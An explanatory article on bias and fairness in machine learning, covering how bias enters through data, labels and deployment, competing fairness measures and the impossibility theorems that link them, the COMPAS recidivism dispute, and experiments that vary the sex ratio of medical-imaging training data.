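# Bias and fairness in AI models: how bias enters through data and human judgement, and how it is detected

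## What bias and fairness mean in a machine learning system

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Employers use it to filter job applications, lenders use it to judge credit risk, and courts in the United States consult statistical scores when deciding bail. People use "algorithmic bias" to mean that such a system serves some groups worse than others, and "fairness" to mean the standard it fails to meet. Neither term has one agreed meaning, and much of the argument about particular systems comes from people using them in different senses.

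The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces research on the subject back at least to a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum. It also explains that organisations want these systems because statistical predictions are more accurate than expert judgement in many head-to-head comparisons. In one 2002 study, automated loan underwriting was also less racially disparate. The worry is partly about scale. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that one prejudiced recruiter can judge a few dozen résumés a day, while an automated system can process thousands almost at once.

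### How a model is built

For example, a company that hires customer-service staff might want a tool to choose which applicants to interview. Its data are the records of 1,000 people it hired in the past. Each record holds features (grades, interview score, work history, home address) and a label, which is the answer the model will learn to predict. The label here is the manager's verdict after two years, "good" or "not good". The managers are in effect the annotators (the people who assign labels), though none of them had a training set in mind when giving their verdicts.

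Engineers then split the records. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a similar example, in which 600 of 1,000 examples are used for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The final test measures how well the model works on records not used in training. The finished model gives each applicant a score, and the company picks a cutoff and puts the tool into use. This year's applicants may not resemble the people in the old records, all of whom the company had chosen to hire. The people it hires now will supply the next round of training data, which is why Barocas and colleagues draw the process as a loop.

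Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on the basis of which the law or an organisation forbids unfair treatment. Race, religion, age and disability are others. Suppose that managers labelled 60 percent of the men in the records "good" and 50 percent of the women. These are the groups' base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome the model predicts. Because they are based on managers' labels, they may not reflect how well people worked. Suppose also that the tool invites 120 of 400 male applicants and 40 of 200 female applicants. The selection rates, the shares that receive the favourable decision, are then 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women.

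A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. It can be a feature that reveals a protected attribute. Barocas and colleagues give the example of the age at which someone started programming, which correlates with gender in the present-day United States. A proxy can also be a measurable target used in place of the real one, such as the manager's rating in place of "good employee". Barocas and colleagues regard faults in the target as especially serious, because even a model that predicts a faulty target accurately is predicting the wrong thing.

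Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, broadly fit the same outline. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, where the actual next word serves as the label. They then adjust the model using the judgements of annotators who compare its answers. A company can use such a model to rank job applications even if it has no hiring records of its own. People outside the company still chose the text, instructed the annotators and decided what to test.

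### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, a measurement is biased when it consistently errs in the same direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this from random error, which can distort any single result but balances out on average. Statistical bias need not involve social groups. If a company's software adds half a point to every interview score, the scores are biased, but the order of the candidates stays the same and no group gains or loses. The report acknowledges that the statistical view does not cover the full range of risks.

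"Bias" can also mean a difference in how a model behaves towards groups, such as a gap in selection rates or in how often it makes mistakes. There are several formal measures of these differences, and they can conflict. Suppose the job is answering calls in Portuguese and the company tests fluency without error. Applicants born in Brazil or Portugal will pass more often than others, so the tool's selection rates will differ by national origin, although few people would call the requirement unfair.

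Most people outside the field use "bias" to mean unfair treatment. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, an introductory text on EU law, describes discrimination as putting someone at a disadvantage, for no good reason, compared with people in a similar situation who belong to another socially salient group. This can happen even when the model is accurate and treats groups equally. For example, a hiring tool might score every applicant correctly and select disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same rate, but the recruiter who receives its list might demand a medical history only from the disabled applicants. An audit of the model alone would not detect this discrimination.

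*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias broadly as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the figures it cites, women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but deciding whether either deviation is a moral problem requires further facts and a moral standard. A claim of bias is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. Removing bias by one standard can also add it by another. A developer who leaves out a variable because the law forbids its use may make the predictions statistically worse, and one who trains a healthcare model on data that reflect a more just distribution than the present one deliberately introduces a statistical bias.

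The hiring tool shows how hard it can be to tell which meaning applies. Barocas and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts performance ratings from grades and interview scores. It isn't given candidates' group membership, but it still selects one group less often because that group's past ratings are lower. Those ratings may be lower because managers marked the group's members down. The workplace may also have been hostile enough to depress their actual performance, in which case the ratings are accurate and the unfairness is in the workplace. Schooling may have differed before anyone applied, or the groups may differ intrinsically. Several of these explanations may apply at once, and the hiring data alone can't show how much each contributes.

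### Different treatment and unequal effects

US courts recognize two kinds of employment discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as using a hiring tool that subtracts points from women's scores. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. For example, a tool that rejects every applicant with a year's gap in employment will reject more women if more women have taken time out to raise children.

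*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that courts handle treatment and impact cases differently. In a treatment case, they usually ask what the employer would have done if the applicant's protected attribute had been different and everything else the same. In an impact case under employment law, the applicant first shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates (US guidelines use a ratio of four-fifths as a rough warning line). The employer may then give a business justification, but the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would meet the employer's aims with less discriminatory effect. An unequal effect is therefore not unlawful in itself. The impact doctrine grew out of a case against a company that began requiring aptitude tests for promotion the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect.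 Lawyers still disagree about whether the doctrine's purpose is to expose hidden intent of that sort or to limit unjustified inequality in general.

*When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, argues that a ban on intentional discrimination reaches few machine learning systems, since most of their designers never set out to discriminate. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that in 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases, which don't require proof of intent. The commission's position is that liability without intent exceeds its authority and in effect requires companies to make decisions by race.

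Barocas and colleagues describe a 2016 investigation of Amazon's same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the share of white residents whose neighbourhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. That reply is compatible with the finding, because a system can produce a racial gap without using race explicitly. Barocas and colleagues add that there would have been no comparable outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The gap troubles people because it follows long-standing patterns of segregation.

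Deleting the protected attribute from the data stops a model from using it directly but does little about unequal effects, because other features carry much of the same information. Deleting those features too would remove useful information. For example, years of programming experience correlate with gender, but they also help predict whether a person can program.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sort the causes of harm by the stage of the machine learning process at which they arise. They use "harm" to mean both withholding an opportunity or resource, such as a job, and stereotyping or stigmatising a group.

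| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data record the world accurately, and a model that repeats the pattern does harm. | Word embeddings, numerical representations of words that a program derives from large bodies of text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men. |
| Representation | The sample holds too few people from some group for the model to work well on them. | About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 2.1 percent from India; classifiers trained on it do worse on "bridegroom" when the picture is from India or Pakistan. |
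| Measurement | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or a poorer one for some groups. | COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, relies on arrests as a measure of crime, although police watch minority communities more closely. |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. | In tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, words that look aggressive to a general-purpose tool can be a local rapper's lyrics. |
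| Learning | A choice about training widens gaps between groups. | Pruning, which makes a model smaller, can cost most accuracy on under-represented examples, because the smaller model keeps what is frequent. |
| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the people on whom the model will be used. | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of two common face benchmarks, so tests on them missed how badly commercial tools performed on that group. |
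| Deployment | People use the model in a way that does not match the problem it was built for. | Courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. |

The categories overlap, according to the paper, and a single system can have several of these biases. Evaluation bias differs a little from the rest because it doesn't change the model but lets a poor one pass evaluation.

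Only the top three rows concern how the data was produced, which is one reason the paper objects to the common remark that a system misbehaves because "the data is biased". The other reason is that the remark treats data as a fixed object and ignores the decisions that produced it, so it doesn't help identify what to change. The paper illustrates this with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Her dataset has too few women, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the retrained model improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates women as less suitable for a laboratory job. He also adds many more women to his data, but his model doesn't improve because all his labels, including those on the new records, come from human ratings that disadvantaged women.

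In the paper's notation, *X* and *Y* are the applicants' real qualities and real suitability. A sampling step *s* determines whose records enter the dataset. Measuring step *r* turns *X* into the recorded features *X′*, and measuring step *t* turns *Y* into the recorded labels *Y′*. Collecting more data changes *s*, but if the fault is in *t*, the new records pass through the same *t* and have the same fault.

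Suppose that 60 percent of both the men and the women at the customer-service company do the job well, but managers wrongly mark down one in six of the women who do. The recorded base rate for women is then 50 percent. With 100 women on file, the recorded share will typically fall within about five points of 50, and with 10,000, within about half a point. More data reduces the random error but leaves the ten-point systematic error unchanged. A different way of rating people would help.

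The example of the two colleagues is a thought experiment, so finding out how often extra data fails this way in real systems requires measurement. Suresh and Guttag offer no checklist of remedies because they do not think a general one exists.

There is also no general test for fairness. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook, states that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and the available methods serve different purposes. Mathematical proofs show which definitions of fairness can be satisfied at the same time. To find out whether a feature of the data causes a disparity, researchers change that feature, retrain the model and compare the results. Studies of annotators show how far a label depends on who assigned it, and inspecting a dataset before training can reveal who is missing from it. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports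 a model's performance for each group, shows where the model fails but not why. In a matched-pair experiment, the tester submits the same application under different names to see whether the name alone changes the result. Finding out what happened to actual applicants, patients and claimants requires records from systems in use.

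## What the mathematics of fairness measures proves

Researchers have defined equal treatment mathematically in several ways, and their proofs about these definitions apply to any method of prediction, including human judgement.

### The measures

For the hiring tool, let *Y* be whether an applicant is qualified (1 if so, 0 if not), *S* the tool's score, *Ŷ* the decision (1 if the company invites the applicant) and *A* the applicant's group. P(*Ŷ* = 1 given *A* = *a*) is then the share of group *a* that the company invites. Five common fairness measures each require some quantity to be the same in every group.

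| Measure | In words | What must be equal for every group *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (or statistical parity) | Groups have the same selection rate. | P(*Ŷ* = 1 given *A* = *a*) |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified people have the same chance of selection, so true positive rates (TPR) are equal. | P(*Ŷ* = 1 given *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) |
| Equalised odds | True positive rates are equal, and so are false positive rates (FPR). | P(*Ŷ* = 1 given *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0 |
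| Predictive parity | The same share of the people selected are qualified, so positive predictive values (PPV) are equal. | P(*Y* = 1 given *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) |
| Calibration within groups | Of the people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are qualified in each group, and so on for every score. | P(*Y* = 1 given *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*), which must also equal *s* |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds compare the tool's predictions across groups for people with the same actual outcome, *Y*. Predictive parity and calibration compare actual outcomes across groups for people who received the same prediction or score. Demographic parity does not use *Y*.

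Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), they did so because even a model with no errors violates demographic parity when base rates differ. A calibrated score can violate predictive parity. If calibrated scores are mostly near 0.9 for the invited men and near 0.7 for the invited women, the invited men will turn out qualified more often.

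Some definitions of fairness concern individuals instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a model to treat similar people similarly, written as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). Here d(x, y) is how different people x and y are for the purpose at hand, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the model gives person x each outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 0.1. A model that gives everyone the same chance always passes, so the aim is to find the most accurate model that passes. Somebody still has to decide how to measure d, and most of the disagreement about fairness would reappear in that decision.

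*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For someone with features *x* in group *a*, P(*Ŷ* = 1 given *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) must not change when *A* is hypothetically set to another group. To apply this definition, an analyst needs a causal model of what else would have changed, such as the person's schooling.

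Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this equivalence. Without modification, an algorithm can satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness. For example, a tool that invites men with even application numbers and women with odd ones to interview would invite about half of each sex, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had been of the other sex.

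### An identity that links the error rates

The best-known conflict between these measures follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN qualified members, and the tool selects TPR × pN of them. For each correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because PPV is the share of selections that are correct. Multiplying gives the number of people wrongly selected, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N unqualified people gives the false positive rate:

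FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) set out this identity and its consequences in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If two groups have the same TPR and the same PPV, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rates can only match if p/(1 − p) matches too. When base rates differ, a tool therefore cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, however it is trained. The exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because its PPV is then 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

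Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose also that the tool has a true positive rate (TPR) and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected (TPR 0.8) | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 4 |
| All selected (PPV 0.8) | 50 | 20 |
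| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It violates equalised odds because an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. It also violates demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 0.4, half the 0.8 threshold in the US four-fifths guideline.

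Correcting one disparity creates another problem. The company could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent by inviting 16 of its unqualified members instead of 4, but then only half of group B's invitations would go to qualified people. It could invite 35 people from each group, but group B has only 20 qualified members, so at least 15 of its invitations would go to unqualified people, while at least 15 qualified people in group A would not be invited.

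### The COMPAS dispute

The same arithmetic lay behind a public argument in 2016 about COMPAS, a score made by the company Northpointe to predict reoffending. The US news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was charged with a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

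| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk rating indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no predictive bias by race. In reply to Northpointe, ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of those rated higher risk had reoffended in both groups, but pointed again to the people the score had misclassified.

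ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures right, but ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared predictive values. With base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the identity makes it nearly impossible for both measures to be equal across the two groups. If white defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants, their lower base rate alone would have made their false positive rate 27 percent. This accounts for most of the gap between the actual rates of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had instead had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, about 70 percent of Black defendants rated higher risk would have reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with that rating. A judge would then have had reason to interpret the same rating differently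 by race.

Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff too low. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remains at a cutoff of 7, and by ProPublica's count the gap in false positives grows to three to one when only scores of 8 and above count as high risk. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had similar criminal records and the same later reoffending. This is a more detailed version of the error-rate comparison, since it also compares defendants with the same outcome, so it doesn't contradict Northpointe either.

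The score did much worse on predictive parity between the sexes. Among people rated high risk, 47.5 percent of the women reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The general theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. It involves three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among those who do not. No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

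The proof uses the fact that a calibrated score's average in each group equals the group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Suppose qualified people average 0.7 in both groups and unqualified people average 0.2. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, the groups average 0.45 and 0.30, but calibration requires 0.50 and 0.20. The group averages differ by only half as much as the base rates because the averages for qualified and unqualified people are only 0.5 apart. The two differences can match only if every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, the conditions are easy to meet, but one way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing between people.

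Researchers had found such conflicts decades before Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues did. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that they cannot all hold at once. They also prove, for scores, that any two of the main families of measures conflict when base rates differ. A score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds carries no information about the outcome. Only a perfect score satisfies both equalised odds and calibration. No score satisfies both demographic parity and calibration, because calibration requires each group's average score to match its base rate, while demographic parity requires the averages to be equal.

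Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is broader. Many fairness criteria compare two groups' averages of some function of people's features, such as whether the model selects them. The theorem treats the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction in which to measure it. A finite list of criteria tests only a limited number of directions, so a model can satisfy the whole list and still fail another criterion because the groups differ in an untested direction. This can happen even when base rates are equal. A longer, well-chosen list shrinks the worst remaining difference. But the theorem counts any difference in features as a possible violation, and many differences are not unfair to anyone, so it is better evidence against certifying a model with a checklist than for the claim that every model is unfair.

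Converting the data into new features that carry no information about group does not solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features with all group information removed, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) concludes that meeting only one of these conditions also creates conflicts. Features that look the same across groups overall conflict with equalised odds and with calibration, while features that look the same only among people with the same outcome conflict with demographic parity. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) derives limits on equal performance even when there is only one measure to satisfy. Some of these limits come from the task itself, and others come from the learning algorithm or the model's architecture.

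### Which measure should count

Both sides of the COMPAS argument can appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, points out that this principle doesn't settle the argument, because it can mean either that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend or that people who behave the same should get the same score.

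One position is that everyone should face the same criteria, whatever the result. A judge who releases all defendants with less than a 30 percent chance of reoffending applies one rule to everyone. The groups' error rates will still differ, because they depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the cutoff, which no single defendant can change. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that the most common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether people at the margin are all held to the same standard.

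The philosopher Brian Hedden tests statistical measures of fairness with a thought experiment about people who carry biased coins and sit in two rooms. In a simplified version, every coin in room A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, every coin in room B has a 40 percent chance, and a predictor reports exactly those chances. No predictor could do better, and this one doesn't take the room into account. But if a chance above 50 percent counts as a prediction of heads, everyone in room A whose coin lands tails is a false positive, and nobody in room B is. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical measures, only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

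It is unclear how much Hedden's coin example shows about people. In a summary of their reply for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some critics argue that Hedden's argument doesn't cover most automated decision systems in use today, and that other measures might be necessary for some of those systems. Hellman's entry reports two further objections. Lily Hu notes that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so its meaning always depends on group in some way, as COMPAS scores mean different things for men and women. Grant, another philosopher, points out that a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it, because the available features mostly record poverty, so a lender's score can be calibrated and still leave that person without credit.

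Those who want equal error rates focus on the people the system misjudges. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if people who never reoffend receive higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that adds a fixed penalty for a high-risk rating. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the added penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a penalty of ten extra months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white ones, even if the scores were calibrated. The philosophers Babic and Johnson King hold that a decision-maker must care equally about each group, and they treat a different balance between false positives and false negatives across groups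 as initial evidence of a failure to do so.

The weakness of this position is that base rates affect error rates too. Hellman herself argues that unequal error ratios suggest unfairness but don't prove it, because a decision-maker who weighs the two errors the same way for everyone will still produce different ratios when base rates differ. Equalizing error rates also usually requires using different cutoffs for different groups or adding randomness to some people's results.

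The argument for equal outcomes begins with why base rates differ. If a group has fewer qualified applicants because it had worse schools, or more people with arrest records because of heavier policing, an accurate tool disadvantages the group again because of that earlier injustice. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the impossibility comes from looking at one decision procedure in isolation, and that doing so leads people to approve models that worsen oppression. Demographic parity also has a practical advantage, because it is the only group measure in the table that can be checked without trusting anyone's labels. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, where it would mean rating equal shares of each group as high risk regardless of how many people in each group reoffended. A company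 can also easily satisfy demographic parity in bad faith by selecting the same share of each group, but choosing carefully from one and at random from the other.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Few people need fairness measures to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how many more combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values are possible if each measure may differ slightly between groups. On a grid of possible values, the number of combinations that passed rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations passed as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more passed when the base rates were close to 50 percent.

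A tool could meet this standard even with the COMPAS base rates. If it had true positive rates of 52 percent for Black and 57 percent for white defendants, and PPVs of 65 and 60 percent, its false positive rates would be about 30 and 25 percent, so every gap would be within five points. But to move from the actual figures to these, a court would have to raise the cutoff for Black defendants and lower it a little for white ones, which people who want a single standard for all defendants would not accept.

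Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people that a model could select within the tolerances. For employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women were 49 and 44 percent, they found such groups for any number of people selected. For results on a Ukrainian language examination, where the rates were 11 and 4 percent, they found none. Because the search used the true outcomes, it can show that a suitable group exists, but not that a model could learn to select it from the available features. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a model's actual predictions to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. They report improving several measures at once with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on results of this kind to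 argue that conflicts between measures need not be an obstacle to responsible AI.

Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score that nearly satisfies their three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. Bell's results are compatible with this because five points is a fairly generous tolerance, but with a smaller tolerance, a score would have to be closer to one of the exceptions.

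Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put an exact figure on what is left over. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the population as a whole, they prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

Imbalance is the gap in scores between groups among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap in outcomes among people with the same score, both weighted by how many people are affected and how far the groups overlap. In the hiring example, group A makes up 71 percent of the qualified and 38 percent of the unqualified, so the multiplier is the difference, 0.33. Halving the tool's mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to another, and one that reduces accuracy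 increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin tested existing fairness methods on COMPAS and other standard datasets and found that they mostly reduced accuracy, lowering one kind of unfairness but raising another and increasing the total. The terms can be positive or negative, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other in the total without helping anybody.

The result also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a continuous outcome, spread evenly from 0 to 1, in which the model's only input is whether each person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. If one group makes up 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower, and group membership depends on nothing else, the scores are calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are imperfect. The case is artificial, but it shows that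 the impossibility doesn't necessarily apply to predictions of quantities such as income.

Another response is to accept that the measures conflict and choose between them by how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false positive from COMPAS does serious harm if it leads to jail, but may help the person if it leads to a place on a support programme. For a school that predicts which pupils will fail so that it can offer them tutoring, Bell and colleagues suggest watching the false negative rate, because the pupils who lose out are those the model misses. The same error can also harm one group more than another, as when bail is set too high for people with no savings. Robert Long, whom Hellman's entry cites, would set different cutoffs in such cases. Weighing harms this way narrows the choice a good deal, but people still have to agree on how serious each harm is.

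Another option is to change the decision instead of the measure, for example by offering support instead of detention. Green's proposal takes a similar approach. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) analyses a version in which people respond to the consequences they face. Its procedure first equalises error rates by adding randomness to some results, then adjusts the size of the fine or reward for each group until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal, and the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity disappears. However, the same decision may carry a larger penalty for one group than for another. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept, though that acceptance would not necessarily extend to fines that depended openly on race. The approach can only work where people choose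 the outcome, as with paying taxes, so it cannot help a hospital that predicts cancer.

### What proof leaves open

The theorems establish which combinations of fairness measures are possible, but not which combination a court or an employer should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on how the decision affects people and why the groups differ, and the formulas include neither.

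The proofs also take *Y* as given. The COMPAS data record charges, not offences, and the managers at the customer-service company marked down one in six of the women who did the job well. The true base rates for men and women at the company were equal, so the conflict need not have arisen. In the records, the rates are 60 percent for men and 50 percent for women, and a score calibrated to those records will on average rate women below men who work just as well. An analyst with only the records could compute every measure in this section correctly and would not find the managers' errors.

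## Experiments that change the training data

To test whether a feature of the data causes a disparity, researchers change that feature, retrain the model and test both versions on the same people. If nothing else differed, and the gap between groups changes by more than it varies between repeated runs, the change in the data caused the difference. It is harder to say how large the effect would be in a working system. A hospital's model has its own mix of patients and its own cutoff, and doctors may overrule it. Experimenters also often use extreme training sets, such as one with no women, that a developer would be unlikely to choose.

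### Too few examples of a group

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a large group counts more than a small one. Suppose a disease produces a blood reading above 50 in men and above 40 in women, readings in both sexes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the model must use one cutoff for everyone. The training set has 900 men and 100 women.

| Cutoff | Men misdiagnosed | Women misdiagnosed | Total errors |
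|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 40 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Training selects 50, the cutoff with the fewest errors. This cutoff classifies every man correctly but misses the women with readings between 40 and 50, who are one in six of the women with the disease. If the training set had 500 men and 500 women, every cutoff from 40 to 50 would produce 50 errors. Balancing the data would remove the reason to favour men, but any single cutoff would still misdiagnose some people. A model with a separate cutoff for each sex could avoid these errors if the training set included enough women to learn theirs.

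Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a neural network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets in which women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the images. They kept the size of the sets fixed and the number of cases of each disease equal for men and women, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it.

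Models trained on images of one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex supplied 25 percent of the training images, its average AUC across the diseases was already significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The pattern held for two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays. An AUC doesn't translate directly into missed diagnoses, because those depend on the cutoff a hospital chooses.

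In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the same two collections but used one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. The sex ratio still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but did not explain every gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men in one collection whatever the share of women in training, and better on women in the other.

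One suggested cause was breast tissue, which can obscure part of the lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that human radiologists have difficulty with it too. But the gap remained when Weng's team cropped out the lower two fifths of each image. Anatomy should also produce the same gap in both collections, yet large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only when the team tested on the first collection, whichever collection they had trained on. That suggests a problem in the test data, possibly wrong labels, which the team found signs of.

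*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes another possible cause. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and the models were more likely to miss the disease in patients without one. A model that relies on drains works best on patients already diagnosed, and it will perform differently for men and women if drains are more common in one sex's images.

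Newer experiments also find that the sex ratio of the training data matters, but less simply than Larrazabal and colleagues' results suggest. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a standard model performed equally well for both sexes when women supplied 50, 75 or 95 percent of the training images, and performed better for women than for men only when all the images came from women. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports that models of brain anatomy tended to make smaller errors for whichever sex dominated the training set, though the effect was small even at a ratio of ten to one.

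### Past discrimination recorded as fact

A model trained on plenty of examples from every group can still learn to treat one of them worse. A model that perfectly predicts the ratings at the customer-service company will repeat the managers' mistake about women, and the final test won't expose it because the test labels contain the same mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Amazon's 2018 hiring tool as an example of historical bias, in which accurate data describe an unjust past. The case illustrates the problem but isn't an experiment, since nobody outside Amazon could change the records and retrain the tool.

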